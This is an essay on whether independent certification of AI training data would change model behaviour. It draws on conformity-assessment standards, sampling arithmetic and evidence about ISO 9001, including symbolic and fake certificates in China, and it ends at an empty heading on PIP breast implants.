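# Would third-party certification of training data change how AI systems behave?

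## What a training-data certificate says and how it could change a model

A training-data certificate is a written statement, from a body independent of both the developer and its customers, that the data behind an AI system meet a published standard. This practice, called third-party certification, is familiar from organic food, electrical goods and factory quality systems, but it is new for AI data. The non-profit Fairly Trained certifies developers that license their training data, and the European Union and China require developers to describe their data or check samples of them. Some legal scholars also want outside auditors to certify data for bias or privacy.

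Supporters of certification hope that a model trained on certified data will treat people more fairly and give fewer dangerous answers. That depends on how data shape a model and on what the certifier examined.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A large language model is a program that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, which start out random. During pretraining, the developer feeds the model a very large and varied collection of text, much of it from the web. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and programming, as well as whatever else people have put online, including bad medical advice. The pretrained model can continue almost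 any text, but it is an unreliable assistant because it may respond to a question with more questions.

Fine-tuning, or post-training, turns a pretrained model into a product using a much smaller and more deliberately chosen dataset. Developers usually begin with example conversations that the model learns to imitate. They may then show it pairs of answers with the better one marked, and finally have it write its own answers and use a scoring rule to reward the good ones. In that last step, called reinforcement learning, much of the training data is the model's own output. An auditor can read the prompts and the scoring rule beforehand, but not the text the model will produce in training.

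*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an unusually open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, sets out pretraining, a "midtraining" stage and an extension to longer documents, followed by the three kinds of fine-tuning just described. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), pretraining the 7-billion-parameter version took 5.93 trillion tokens, the next two stages together took 150 billion, and post-training took 45 billion. Post-training therefore supplied less than one per cent of the total, but a person reading 300 tokens a minute without sleep would still need about 285 years to read that data, and more than 37,000 years to read the pretraining text. Any certifier therefore has to work from samples, software or the developer's records.

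### Who does what in certification

Industry standards are often written by ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, which publishes requirements but doesn't issue certificates. An applicant, such as an AI developer or a company that sells datasets, asks a certification body to audit it against the standard. If it passes, the certification body issues a certificate that the applicant can show to buyers. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, may check that the certification body is competent. ISO points out that accreditation is optional, so a certificate can be genuine even if no accreditation body has checked the certifier's competence.

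ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines "third party" more strictly than ordinary speech does, as someone who is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user in the thing being assessed. A consultant who audits a developer's data on the developer's behalf and under its control is therefore a first party, even if the consultant works for an outside firm. The standard lists data among the things that can be assessed, along with products, processes and organisations, so a data certificate needs no new category. It also states that a statement of conformity does not by itself amount to a legal guarantee.

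A more important distinction is between certifying how an organisation works and certifying what it makes. ISO 9001, the best-known quality standard, leads to a management-system certificate. *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, a 2009 joint statement by the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and ISO, explains that the standard sets requirements for an organisation's quality management system, "not for its products". A certified firm's products are therefore not themselves certified and need not be superior. Whether they did improve is an empirical question. IAF and ISO's *Expected Outcomes for Certification to ISO 22000* makes the same point about food safety, where a company with a certified system may still have to recall its food. A product certificate, by contrast, is based on tests of the product.

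A training dataset falls between these two. An auditor can test it directly, as one tests a product, but a chatbot's buyer is buying something made from the dataset, not the dataset itself. Certifying the data therefore does not by itself certify the chatbot.

The certifier's specific claim about the training data also matters. The certifier may claim that the data were lawfully sourced, meaning that the developer held licences or that people consented to the use of their personal data. This can matter a great deal to a novelist but have no bearing on whether the model recommends a dangerous dose of a drug. A claim that the content is acceptable, for instance that it contains no abuse or harmful advice, is the most likely to bear on what the model later writes. Or the certifier may vouch only for a sound process, the data equivalent of ISO 9001, in which the developer documents where data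 come from, filters them and keeps records.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes a rubric that scores process and outcome in separate columns. The process column covers whether the team has a procedure for assessing legal and ethical requirements, and the outcome column covers whether its use of data is in fact legally and ethically justified. In a single audit, a team could do well in one column and badly in the other.

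ISO/IEC's vocabulary distinguishes verification, which confirms a claim about events that have already happened, from validation, which confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. Certifiers of training data mostly offer verification, but buyers who want to know how a model will behave next month are asking for something closer to validation.

### Four conditions for a change in behaviour

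A certificate can change what a model does only if the data have the certified property, the model was trained on those data, the property affects the model's behaviour, and the developer acts differently because of certification.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a general-purpose chatbot on 200,000 example conversations and applies for a certificate that the conversations contain no harmful advice. The standard defines harmful advice as instructions that would help someone injure themselves or others. An honest and competent auditor draws 1,000 conversations at random, finds no harmful advice in them, and certifies the dataset.

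If 200 of the 200,000 conversations contain harmful advice, the chance that the sample misses all of them is about 37 per cent. (Each bad conversation has a 99.5 per cent chance of staying out of the sample, and 0.995 to the power of 200 is roughly 0.37.) The certificate would then correctly report that an audit to the standard found nothing, but buyers would wrongly assume that the dataset contains no harmful advice. A narrow definition of harmful advice can mislead buyers in the same way, even when the sample misses nothing. If the definition covers only advice that helps someone cause injury, a conversation that recommends a ruinous loan passes.

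Suppose a dataset is perfectly clean when it is audited. Two months later, the developer adds 5,000 conversations from customer logs to fix complaints about the chatbot's tone, and trains on the enlarged set. The certificate is still true of the file the auditor saw, but it does not cover the additions. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether a developer really used the data it disclosed from whether it disclosed all the data it used. The second is very hard to settle from outside, because an investigator has to know which missing data to test for. Even when a developer is honest, buyers can be confused about which model a certificate covers. The Olmo team, for example, built "Think" and "Instruct" versions with separate fine-tuning sets, and a certificate for one set would not cover the other.

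Suppose next that the developer fine-tunes on exactly the certified file. The model has already been pretrained on web text, and leaving harmful advice out of the file's 200,000 conversations does not remove it from the parameters. If none of those conversations shows the assistant declining a dangerous request, the model may well answer one fluently. A different dataset, with several thousand dangerous requests each followed by a refusal, might produce a safer model, even though a crude keyword filter would reject it.

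The remaining possibility is that the data are clean, complete and effective, but certification changed nothing because the developer had filtered the conversations a year before anyone offered a certificate. The certificate can still help a hospital choose the better of two chatbots. If enough customers choose this way, the models in use improve on average, even though no developer has altered any of them. This effect depends entirely on buyers checking the certificates.

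Shen and colleagues study compulsory disclosure, not certification, but certification could fail in the ways they describe. Rules may ask for the wrong information or go unenforced, and disclosures may not change what developers do. In their comparison with food labels, they cite a 1994 test of random samples by the US Food and Drug Administration, which found that 48 per cent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. That is a fair argument for independent checks. They also report that after rules required producers to disclose sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because over-reporting carried less risk of a penalty. The rule changed producers' behaviour, but it left people with the allergy fewer foods to choose from.

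### Selection and treatment

The condition about developers' conduct is the hardest to check because certified firms can look better than others for reasons unrelated to certification. The invented figures below show the number of harmful answers per 1,000 test questions for six developers, each tested twice. Three of them obtain a data certificate between the two tests.

| Developer | Certificate | Before | After |
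|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 9 | 8 |
| B | yes | 16 | 13 |
| C | yes | 11 | 9 |
| D | no | 27 | 27 |
| E | no | 38 | 35 |
| F | no | 31 | 31 |
| Average, certified | | 12 | 10 |
| Average, uncertified | | 32 | 31 |

In the table, the treatment effect, which is the change that certification itself causes, is a reduction of one harmful answer per 1,000. The certified group improved by two, and the uncertified group improved by one over the same period. The last column alone suggests a much larger effect, because certified developers average 10 harmful answers and the others 31. But 20 points of that 21-point gap existed before anyone held a certificate. They reflect a selection effect, since careful developers were the ones who applied.

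Even that single point depends on the assumption that A, B and C would otherwise have improved at the same pace as D, E and F. If B applied because it had just hired a safety team, its improvement may be due to the team rather than to certification. Researchers can guard against this by following both groups for several years before certification or, better, by offering certification to some applicants at random and making the rest wait.

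If certification has only a selection effect, it won't reform careless developers, but buyers can still use it to identify A, B and C if it is reliable.

### The case for certification

The best argument for certifying training data starts from the fact that buyers cannot see it. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, Digital Trust Council, July 2026) applies the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons" to AI. When buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones, they discount every seller's claims alike, and sellers of good products cannot recover their costs.

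Suppose buyers would pay 100 for a model trained on carefully cleaned data and 60 for one trained on uncleaned data. The careful developer spends 85 per sale and the careless one spends 50. If buyers can't tell which model is which and think each equally likely, they offer 80. The careful developer then loses 5 on every sale, so it stops cleaning or leaves the market, and buyers offer 60 to everyone who remains. Now add a certificate that costs 2 per sale and that only clean data can earn. The careful developer sells at 100 and makes 13 per sale. The careless one sells at 60 and makes 10, so it has a reason to start cleaning its data, and that change would be a treatment effect.

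The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that careless developers can't also get the certificate for 2. If they can, buyers can't use it to identify clean data, and the market goes back to where it was. The second is that buyers will pay enough extra for clean data to cover the added cost of cleaning and certification, which is 37. If they will pay only 30 more, carelessness remains more profitable, however reliable the certificate is.

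Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that publishing training data, or a description of them, puts candid firms at a disadvantage. A firm that documents its system's weaknesses gives regulators, plaintiffs and competitors a guide to them, while a firm that keeps quiet avoids that exposure. Certification can avoid this problem if only the certifier sees the data. Matulionyte, in *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency* (2026), discusses a proposal by Han under which developers would show their training data to a designated body, which would check that they had cleared the copyright. If that body had a duty of confidentiality, trade secrets and personal data could stay private. Matulionyte accepts this and thinks the scheme workable for small or simple datasets, but considers it essentially impossible to clear the rights to each of several billion items, many without any record of who made them.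 Checking for harmful content does not require tracing every author, but it is also difficult at that scale. For both kinds of check, certifying a fine-tuning set is far more realistic than certifying a pretraining corpus.

Several years earlier, the legal scholars Yanisky-Ravid and Hallisey had made a broader proposal in *Equality and Privacy by Design* (2019). They argue that discriminatory results often originate in the data, so they focus on it instead of the algorithm. Under their proposal, auditors would examine datasets, and a public body, or private institutions where no public one exists, would certify those that pass. Firms that follow the scheme would also receive a safe harbour, a form of legal protection, which gives them a reason to clean their data even when customers are indifferent. But the protection attaches to the certified data, so a developer could keep it while the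 model went on discriminating for some other reason.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues want independent bodies to certify deployed systems by their results for the people affected, with data collection as one of many items assessed. They argue that good internal process does not prove good outcomes, and none of the ten existing instruments they reviewed requires evidence that a system benefits anyone. Their argument supports certification in general but gives reason to doubt certificates that cover only the data.

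They also acknowledge that certification "may not change behavior if buyers do not care enough", because price, convenience, speed and brand still drive many purchases. Their evidence of demand is thin. In a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, 73 per cent agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are more likely to succeed financially, but this does not show what any of them would pay. Shen and colleagues add that if every capable model was pretrained on as much of the internet as its developer could collect, buyers who do care about data may have no alternative.

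To create demand for certificates, Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose writing them into procurement rules, insurance pricing and investors' checks. Their precedent is SOC 2, a voluntary audit of how service companies protect customer data, which became close to compulsory once large corporate customers began to demand it. This history doesn't show whether the audit made firms more secure, but it suggests that demand could arise without most buyers changing their minds. If a purchasing rule excludes uncertified models, a developer that wants the contract has to get the certificate, even if buyers won't pay more for a certified model. Whether the developer also has to clean its data depends on how hard it is to get the certificate without doing so.

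## Whether ISO 9001 certification improved products

ISO published its quality-management standard in 1987. By 2015 more than a million organisations in 187 countries had adopted it, according to *Implementation and Impact of ISO 9001* (2015), a doctoral dissertation from Rotterdam. No certificate for training data has a comparable history. If documented procedures and an outside audit lead to better products, the improvement should be visible in some of those organisations' products.

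### What the standard requires

ISO 9001 belongs to the ISO 9000 family of standards, and older studies often call the certificate "ISO 9000". In *ISO 9000 Impact on Product Quality in a Defense Procurement Environment*, Blessner, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2012) trace the family to two standards that the US Department of Defense issued in 1963 for military equipment, and to a 1979 British standard.

A firm that wants the certificate has to work out which of its processes affect its products, document how they should run, and keep records of how they ran. It must set quality objectives, check its output before release, keep faulty items from going out by mistake, and look for the causes of faults so that it can correct them. It also has to audit itself, and its senior managers have to review the results. The certification body's auditor then looks for evidence that the firm has done all this.

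These requirements leave the target for product quality to the firm, its customers and the law. A valve maker can hold the certificate even if one in twenty of its valves leaks, as long as its customers accept that, while a rival with one leaking valve in a thousand can fail the audit for not keeping test records. ISO had little choice, since it wrote a single set of requirements for organisations of every kind.

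There is still reason to expect better products. Corbett, Montes-Sancho and Kirsch (2005), in *The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the United States*, describe the premise that well-defined, documented procedures make output more consistent. A firm that constantly measures quality should catch defects earlier, when they are cheaper to fix. Writing procedures down can expose practices that no longer serve a purpose, and it makes the work easier to teach to new employees. If that is right, a firm that follows ISO 9001 should more often deliver exactly what the customer ordered, whatever that is.

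Most researchers have tested whether ISO 9001 certification improved products by asking managers. Blessner and colleagues note that a clear majority of published studies rely on interviews and surveys, and the results conflict. In 1997 Rao and colleagues reported that certification was associated with better results on all eight quality factors they examined, but in 2002 Quazi and colleagues tried to confirm this and reached the opposite conclusion. Managers who have just spent a year and a lot of money on a certificate are also poor judges of whether it was worthwhile. The studies that follow use records that someone else kept or checked, such as a customer's inspection results or a regulator's findings.

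### Deliveries to a naval shipbuilder

The most direct evidence comes from a large US naval shipbuilder. Between January 2008 and May 2010, it inspected parts as they arrived and recorded whether it accepted each delivery. It accepted a delivery only if both the goods and their paperwork met the order's requirements. This is a fair test of ISO 9001, because the standard is supposed to help firms meet customers' requirements consistently.

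Blessner and colleagues began with 142,566 deliveries. They dropped those that had received less than the usual inspection because the supplier had already done an equivalent one, the goods came from the military's own supply system, or a formal scheme let inspectors skip some lots. That left 46,541 deliveries of 19,228 different parts from 791 suppliers.

| Deliveries compared | Number | Accepted, ISO 9001 suppliers | Accepted, other suppliers |
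|---|---|---|---|
| All | 46,541 | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| From manufacturers | 30,429 | 92.9% | 96.1% |
| From distributors | 16,112 | 96.0% | 95.8% |
| All, ignoring paperwork faults | 46,541 | 97.8% | 98.5% |
| Parts bought from both kinds of supplier | 5,794 | 95.8% | 95.8% |

The first row appears to count against ISO 9001. The shipbuilder rejected 6 per cent of deliveries from suppliers that followed the standard and 4 per cent of deliveries from the rest. The whole difference came from manufacturers. Among distributors, which resell parts made by other firms, Blessner and colleagues found no significant gap.

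The ISO 9001 suppliers still did worse when Blessner and colleagues counted only faults in the goods and excluded errors in the Defense Department's forms, though the gap shrank to 0.7 percentage points. Subtracting the rejections for faulty goods from the total leaves 3.8 per 100 deliveries rejected for paperwork alone in the ISO 9001 group, against 2.5 in the other. The ISO 9001 suppliers were therefore, if anything, worse at paperwork, despite their documentation-heavy quality system.

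Results varied widely by type of product. Blessner and colleagues sorted the parts into 21 groups, one of which was too small to test. The ISO 9001 suppliers did significantly worse in eight groups, including valves, where the shipbuilder accepted 84.6 per cent of their deliveries and 93.3 per cent of the other suppliers'. They did significantly better in four: motors, communications equipment, lighting, and weapons and ammunition. When paperwork faults are excluded, their lead remains only in weapons and ammunition, at 99.4 per cent against 82.6 per cent, and that group had just 191 deliveries.

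#### Comparing the same parts

None of this shows that ISO 9001 did any harm, because the two groups of suppliers were not selling the same things. In an invented example, suppliers sell only bolts and valves, and inspectors accept 98 per cent of bolts and 90 per cent of valves, no matter who made them. If ISO 9001 suppliers deliver equal numbers of each, their acceptance rate is 94 per cent. If the other suppliers deliver three bolts for every valve, theirs is 96 per cent. These rates match the shipbuilder's overall figures, even though no supplier in the example makes better bolts or valves than any other.

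Sorting parts into 21 groups doesn't solve the problem, because one group can contain both a plain shut-off valve and a valve built to a demanding naval specification. Blessner and colleagues therefore looked only at part numbers that the shipbuilder had bought from suppliers both with and without ISO 9001. These parts came in 5,794 deliveries, split almost evenly between 95 ISO 9001 suppliers and 83 others. The acceptance rate was 95.8 per cent for both, so this comparison showed neither the apparent harm found earlier nor any benefit.

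The tie does not rule out a benefit from certification. With about 2,900 deliveries on each side, chance could hide a true difference of about one percentage point in either direction. Since the rejection rate was 4.2 per cent, ISO 9001 might have prevented up to a quarter of rejections without the effect showing up in the comparison. The true margin of error is wider, because deliveries from the same supplier tend to succeed or fail together. The parts compared also made up only an eighth of the deliveries, and they may have been the more standardised items, which many firms can make well and where a quality system helps least.

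The exclusions may also have biased the comparison. ISO 9001 suppliers made 28 per cent of the original deliveries but 46 per cent of those that Blessner and colleagues kept, because the exclusions removed about three-quarters of the other suppliers' deliveries and a little under half of the ISO 9001 suppliers'. If the shipbuilder tended to excuse its most reliable suppliers from full inspection, the comparison is missing many good deliveries from the other suppliers, which would make ISO 9001 look better than it was.

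#### Conformance without a certificate

The study's most serious limitation as evidence about certification is that suppliers could be in the ISO 9001 group without a certificate. They needed only a quality system that conformed to the standard, and Blessner and colleagues point out that a supplier could establish this by assessing itself. Presumably some had passed an outside audit and others had not. If some self-assessed firms rated themselves too generously, their results could have hidden a real benefit among the audited ones. Blessner and colleagues left the comparison of certified and uncertified suppliers to later work.

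Many suppliers in the study, both certified and uncertified, also followed one of the 1963 military standards from which ISO 9001 descends. When an uncertified supplier did so, the study was comparing ISO 9001 with an older, similar quality system. A firm with decades of defence work may also have known the shipbuilder's specifications better than a newcomer did. The similar results therefore can't show that quality systems are useless, but they do give a buyer reason to doubt that requiring ISO 9001 will bring better parts. Blessner and colleagues advise purchasers to be cautious about requiring it, since doing so may raise prices.

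### Inspections of medical-device plants

In *The Influence of ISO 9000 Certification on Process Compliance*, Gray, Anand and Roth (2015) matched plants that held certificates with similar uncertified plants and followed both over time. The plants made medical devices, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected them whether or not they were certified. The researchers used these inspections, which were independent of the plants and their certification bodies, to measure how well each plant followed proper procedures.

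Plants that certified in the early years of the certificate's spread tended to comply significantly better than their matched counterparts. The advantage was smaller for plants that certified later, and compliance deteriorated over time after certification.

This is the clearest result in the standard's favour, and the decline makes it stronger evidence that certification had an effect. If certified plants had simply been better run all along (a selection effect), their compliance would have no obvious reason to slip once they had the certificate. A plant that tightened its procedures for the audit and then relaxed would show this kind of slow decline. But plants may also have applied when they happened to be at their best and then drifted back to normal, and matching on observable characteristics can't rule that out.

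The difference between early and late adopters also has at least two possible explanations. Early adopters may have wanted the discipline, while later ones may have wanted a document their competitors already had. Or uncertified plants may have improved in the meantime, leaving a smaller gap between them and certified plants. Either way, a buyer who learned from the first certificates that certified plants were more compliant would have overestimated the value of later certificates.

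Process compliance also doesn't guarantee product quality. A plant can follow its sterilisation procedure exactly and still produce a badly designed catheter. Gray and colleagues chose to study compliance because it is the first thing ISO 9001 should affect. That choice is sensible, but compliance doesn't show whether patients received better devices. After ISO reorganised the standard around processes in 2000, the FDA wrote that it saw no safety or quality benefit in device makers completely changing their documentation structure to match. This comment was about how firms arrange their documents and did not assess certification itself.

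### Survival, growth and injuries in California

In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) studied a much broader set of firms, nearly 1,000 companies in California, and asked what happened to employers and their workers after the employer adopted ISO 9001. They used each firm's size, wages, sales, injury record, industry and region to estimate how likely it was to adopt the standard, then paired each adopter with a non-adopter that had been about equally likely to adopt it.

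The adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Those that survived had faster growth in sales, employment, payroll and average earnings than surviving non-adopters. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

The survival result is too large to credit easily to the standard alone. In the online appendix, Levine and Toffel estimate that an adopter's risk of closing at any given time was about one-twentieth of its matched counterpart's. An owner who expects to shut down next year is unlikely to spend this year preparing for an audit, which would produce such a gap even if certification did nothing. To address this, Levine and Toffel checked credit ratings and how promptly the firms paid their bills. The two groups looked alike on both measures at the time of adoption, so visible financial trouble doesn't explain the difference. But a credit rating would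 not reflect an owner's plans to retire, sell up or expand.

The fall in injuries is more relevant here because it concerns what happened on the shop floor. It was small, and the earlier trends reported in the appendix are a reason for caution. In the years before adoption, the adopters' injury rates had risen by about 16 per cent on one measure, while the matched firms' had fallen by about 4 per cent. Injuries tend to drop back after a bad spell whatever the employer does. A second measure of the earlier trend shows a much smaller gap, so this tendency may explain only part of the decline. The results at least do not support the fear that standardised procedures make work more dangerous.

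### Why growth is not evidence of quality

Customers can buy more from a certified firm because of the certificate itself, so higher sales after certification don't show that the products got better. Suppose two valve makers each sell 1,000 valves a month, of which 4 per cent leak, and a shipyard that buys 400 from each decides to deal only with certified suppliers. Only one maker gets the certificate. It now sells 1,400 valves a month and hires more people, while the other sells 600 and may close. A researcher who compared the two firms would find better growth and survival at the certified one, even though 4 per cent of the valves still leak.

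Terlaak and King developed the general version of this argument in work published in 2006. Corbett and colleagues cite an earlier version, which they say treats ISO 9000 as a signalling mechanism, and report that the sales growth Terlaak and King found was partly consistent with that view. Such a signal can solve the lemons problem if good firms can send it more easily than bad ones. A factory that is already orderly only needs to write down its procedures, while a chaotic one has to reorganise first, so the orderly factory is more likely to apply.

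Certified firms could then grow through selection alone, without any product getting better. The shipbuilder's records provide a rough check on this too. An accurate signal of product quality should have shown up as a higher acceptance rate for the same parts. It didn't, but many of the suppliers may have only declared their own conformity, which is a weaker signal.

Some demand for the certificate doesn't depend on buyers' beliefs about quality. Corbett and colleagues observe that certification may be a condition of a contract, and cite earlier research finding that US firms that exported more to Europe were more likely to seek it. The FDA document also lists customers' wishes as a reason for device makers to want the certificate.

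### Profits and costs

Corbett and colleagues have the strongest financial evidence that certified firms changed internally. They studied publicly traded US manufacturers from 1987 to 1997 and matched 554 certified firms with others in the same industry that had similar assets and a similar return on assets (operating income divided by assets) two years before certification. By the third year after certification, the certified firms' return on assets had improved by 3.9 percentage points more than that of the matched firms, a gain equal to about a quarter of their original return of about 15.7 per cent. By then only 147 firms had enough data. Other ways of choosing the comparison firms gave average gains from 2.3 to 9 points, but every method produced a significant improvement.

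Many certified firms seem to have barely raised their profitability, while that of uncertified firms fell. Corbett and colleagues conclude that the certificate did more to help firms maintain their profits than to increase them, as one would expect of a public standard that any competitor can adopt.

Higher profits could come from the signal alone, so the cost of producing the goods as a share of sales is more informative. At the certified firms it fell by 3.3 percentage points more than at the matched firms, from a starting point of 63 per cent. Less scrap and rework would lower the ratio, but so would higher prices. If goods that cost 63 to make sell for 105.5 instead of 100, the ratio drops by the same 3.3 points even though the goods are no better.

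Timing helps to separate the two explanations. A firm can't show customers a certificate before it has one, but it can run its factory better while it prepares for the audit. Corbett and colleagues found that costs began to fall soon after firms decided to seek certification, and that more than half of the eventual gain in return on assets had arrived by the end of the year they were certified. Their main comparison showed no further significant gain in any single year after that. These results are consistent with preparation changing how the firms worked, and are harder to explain if the certificate did nothing except impress buyers.

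Whether ISO 9001 caused these gains is less certain. Given the size of the effect, Corbett and colleagues think other things probably contributed, since managers who seek certification may be making several improvements at once. In their main comparison, the certified firms had also begun to pull slightly ahead in the year before the matching. They prefer the interpretation that some firms have a capacity for good management that certification brings out, and that a firm without that capacity would gain little from the same audit.

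Other researchers are more sceptical. A 2002 study of Basque firms by Heras and colleagues found that more profitable firms were more likely to seek certification but did not become more profitable as a result. In *Shedding light on causation between ISO 9001 and improved business performance*, Dick, Heras and Casadesús (2008) reviewed the studies that had followed firms over time. They accept that certification has some causal influence, but they also found evidence of a substantial tendency for better-performing firms to choose certification, so the measured benefits may well be inflated.

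### Quality or only documentation

*Implementation and Impact of ISO 9001*, the broadest review, includes a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many earlier studies, and concludes that adopting the standard leads to operational and market benefits in most cases. The benefits vary with country, industry, company size, the version of the standard and the time since certification, and not every employee of a certified company uses the standard in daily work. But these benefits can include a larger market share as well as a lower defect rate, and if most of the earlier studies rely on managers' answers, the pooled result also reflects the managers' optimism.

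ISO 9001 produced more than documents. The medical-device plants complied better with procedures that a government inspector checked, at least for a time. Production costs began to fall relative to sales before the certificate could have influenced any customer. Corbett and colleagues also cite a study by King and Lenox that found some evidence of better environmental performance at firms with ISO 9000 certificates.

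The evidence that customers received better products is much weaker. The only study here that compared the products part for part found no difference. However, it tested conformance to ISO 9001, which was sometimes self-declared, and the alternatives were often the military standards from which ISO 9001 developed. The researchers' findings are consistent with a modest improvement in product quality or none at all, but a large and general improvement is hard to reconcile with the shipbuilder's records.

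Of the four conditions for a data certificate, ISO 9001 best meets the one about conduct. Some firms did act differently because of certification, mostly while preparing for it. The link between the certified property and the result is weaker. Orderly procedures are only loosely connected to whether a valve leaks, and a developer's data records are probably even more loosely connected to what a chatbot tells a patient.

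A data certificate modeled on ISO 9001 would also lack the check that a factory's customers provide. ISO 9001 can leave product quality to the customer because a customer such as the shipbuilder writes a specification for each part and inspects what arrives. The buyer of a chatbot seldom has a specification for its answers and can't inspect them all before they reach the people who will act on them.

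## How firms held ISO 9001 certificates without changing their practice

Compliance at the medical-device plants that Gray and colleagues studied declined after certification, but it had at least improved first. Other firms write a quality manual, pass the audit and go on working as before. This is symbolic implementation, in which a firm holds a certificate without using the certified practices in its daily work. If it is common, a data certificate could spread through the whole AI industry without changing the models.

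### Passing an audit without changing the work

Documents are the only evidence that a firm has done much of what ISO 9001 requires. For example, senior managers have to review how well the quality system is working. Managers who meet every quarter to argue about defects will produce minutes, but a quality manager could also invent all four sets alone in an afternoon. An inspector can test whether a valve leaks under pressure but has no comparable test for whether a meeting took place.

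Besides reading documents, good auditors question machine operators and follow single orders through the factory, looking for records that contradict one another. But the firm nearly always knows when they are coming. An ISO 9001 certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance visit about once a year. An auditor who spends two days a year in a factory that works 250 sees less than 1 per cent of its working days. Auditors have ordinary reasons to give notice, such as needing the right people on site, but it also lets staff spend the week before the visit filling gaps in the logs and rehearsing answers to likely questions, which is most useful to the firms with the most to hide.

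Firms can hold a certificate without changing their practice even when nobody forges records and the auditor is honest. *ISO 9000: Outside the Iron Cage*, Olivier Boiral's 2003 field study of certified organisations in Canada, describes very different responses to the same standard. Some people adopted it with enthusiasm, some followed its procedures as a formality, and some resisted it. A certificate covers the organisation, so a customer can't tell from it which response prevailed in the department that makes the customer's parts.

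### Customers who check

If firms choose symbolic implementation, some should have better reasons than others to do so. Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor tested this idea in *Firm Self-Regulation through International Certifiable Standards* (2006) by surveying 172 suppliers in China. All the suppliers held ISO 9000 certificates, so certification itself could not explain any difference between them. Christmann and Taylor measured the quality of implementation, meaning how far a supplier used the standard in its daily operations rather than only appearing to follow it for the audit.

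Christmann and Taylor found that three things predicted fuller use of the standard: customers' preferences, how closely customers monitored the supplier, and the sanctions the supplier expected from them for noncompliance. They concluded that suppliers choose their level of compliance strategically.

An invented example shows why a firm could rationally hold a certificate without changing its practice. A supplier would spend 100,000 euros a year to run its quality system properly, or 10,000 to maintain only the paperwork. A customer who discovered the pretence would take away business worth 500,000. Pretending saves 90,000 a year, so it pays as long as the yearly chance of discovery is below 18 per cent. If the only check is an announced audit that exposes one pretender in twenty, the expected loss is 25,000, and the supplier keeps pretending. If the certificate and auditor stay the same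 but customers' own visits raise the chance of discovery to one in four, the expected loss is 125,000, and following the standard is cheaper.

The survey can't show whether demanding customers made their suppliers more diligent or chose diligent suppliers in the first place. The suppliers also described their own conduct, and a manager who knows that customers are watching has more reason to claim that the firm follows its procedures. Still, the finding fits what one would expect when a rule is expensive to follow and compliance is easy to fake.

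It also means that a certificate is worth more where some buyers do their own checks. Buyers want certificates so that they can avoid checking, but not all of them have to check. A factory that makes valves for ten shipyards on one production line can't easily follow its procedures only for the shipyard that sends inspectors, so the other nine benefit too. This fails if all ten wait for another shipyard to send an inspector.

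### Four kinds of empty certificate

Some certificates are further from firms' actual practice than any that Christmann and Taylor set out to measure. At the end of 2015, firms in China held close to 300,000 ISO 9001 certificates, about a fifth of the world total. *Faking ISO 9001 in China* (Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral, 2019) identifies four kinds of false or empty certificate, based on 40 long interviews with senior quality managers, consultants and auditors who worked in China or with Chinese suppliers.

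| Kind | What the firm has | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit | A copy of a real certificate with the company name altered | Asking the certification body |
| Unaccredited | A certificate from a body that no accreditor has approved | Checking the body's accreditation |
| Paperwork only | A certificate from an accredited body, based on a basic and often copied manual | Comparing the manual with the factory |
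| Implemented but not in use | A fuller system, written for the firm, with invented records for each audit | Watching the work when nobody expects a visit |

A buyer can detect the first two kinds by tracing the certificate to the certification body and then to its accreditor, as Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral recommend. This was hard in China, where six interviewees complained that there was no central database of certificates. Tracing cannot detect the last two kinds, because those certificates are authentic. Two of the consultants did not consider the second kind necessarily fake, since accreditation is optional.

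About 70 per cent of the interviewees thought counterfeit certificates were a minority, because authentic ones were so easy to buy. One had been offered certification for the equivalent of 6,000 euros. Close to 90 per cent described audits in China as lax, and around 70 per cent said auditors might renew a certificate without visiting the company. One consultant recalled that a certification body opened an office in China and within weeks received about 700 certificates from it for approval. The body's American office recognised them as fakes and closed the Chinese office.

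Several managers told Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral that they ignored the certificate when choosing suppliers and audited all of them equally thoroughly, certified or not. Certificates were so easy to buy that buyers again faced the lemons problem, because they could not use a certificate to tell good suppliers from bad ones.

Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral's study can establish that these certificates exist and how the practice works, but not how common they are. It used a snowball sample, in which the first people interviewed suggest others to approach. This method suits a subject that people discuss only with someone they trust. However, people tend to recommend colleagues who share their views, and colleagues repeat the same stories, so ten similar accounts may go back to two or three events. Some of the interviewees also made their living by auditing suppliers for foreign buyers, a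 service that nobody would need if certificates were reliable. One supply-chain auditor estimated that 50 per cent of the certificates were fake and a consultant said 75 per cent, but these figures are impressions from their own careers.

A much larger survey contradicts them. In 2015 the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) reported that 75 per cent of nearly 7,000 company representatives rated the credibility of certification bodies in China as good or very good. Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral suspect that respondents gave the answer they thought proper, especially since China's national accreditation body had promoted the survey. Both groups had reasons to favour the answers they gave, and an opinion survey of any size doesn't show what happened in an audit.

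Firms normally need 12 to 18 months to put ISO 9001 into practice and obtain the certificate. In the UNIDO survey, 7 per cent of organisations said they had done it in under three months, as did close to 12 per cent of those certified in the previous three years. The companies had no reason to exaggerate this. A few may already have been in excellent order, but the rest probably bought something closer to a manual than a working system. An American accreditation body has also published cases of false certificates from outside China, including from Italy, Spain, Sweden and the United States.

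### PIP's breast implants

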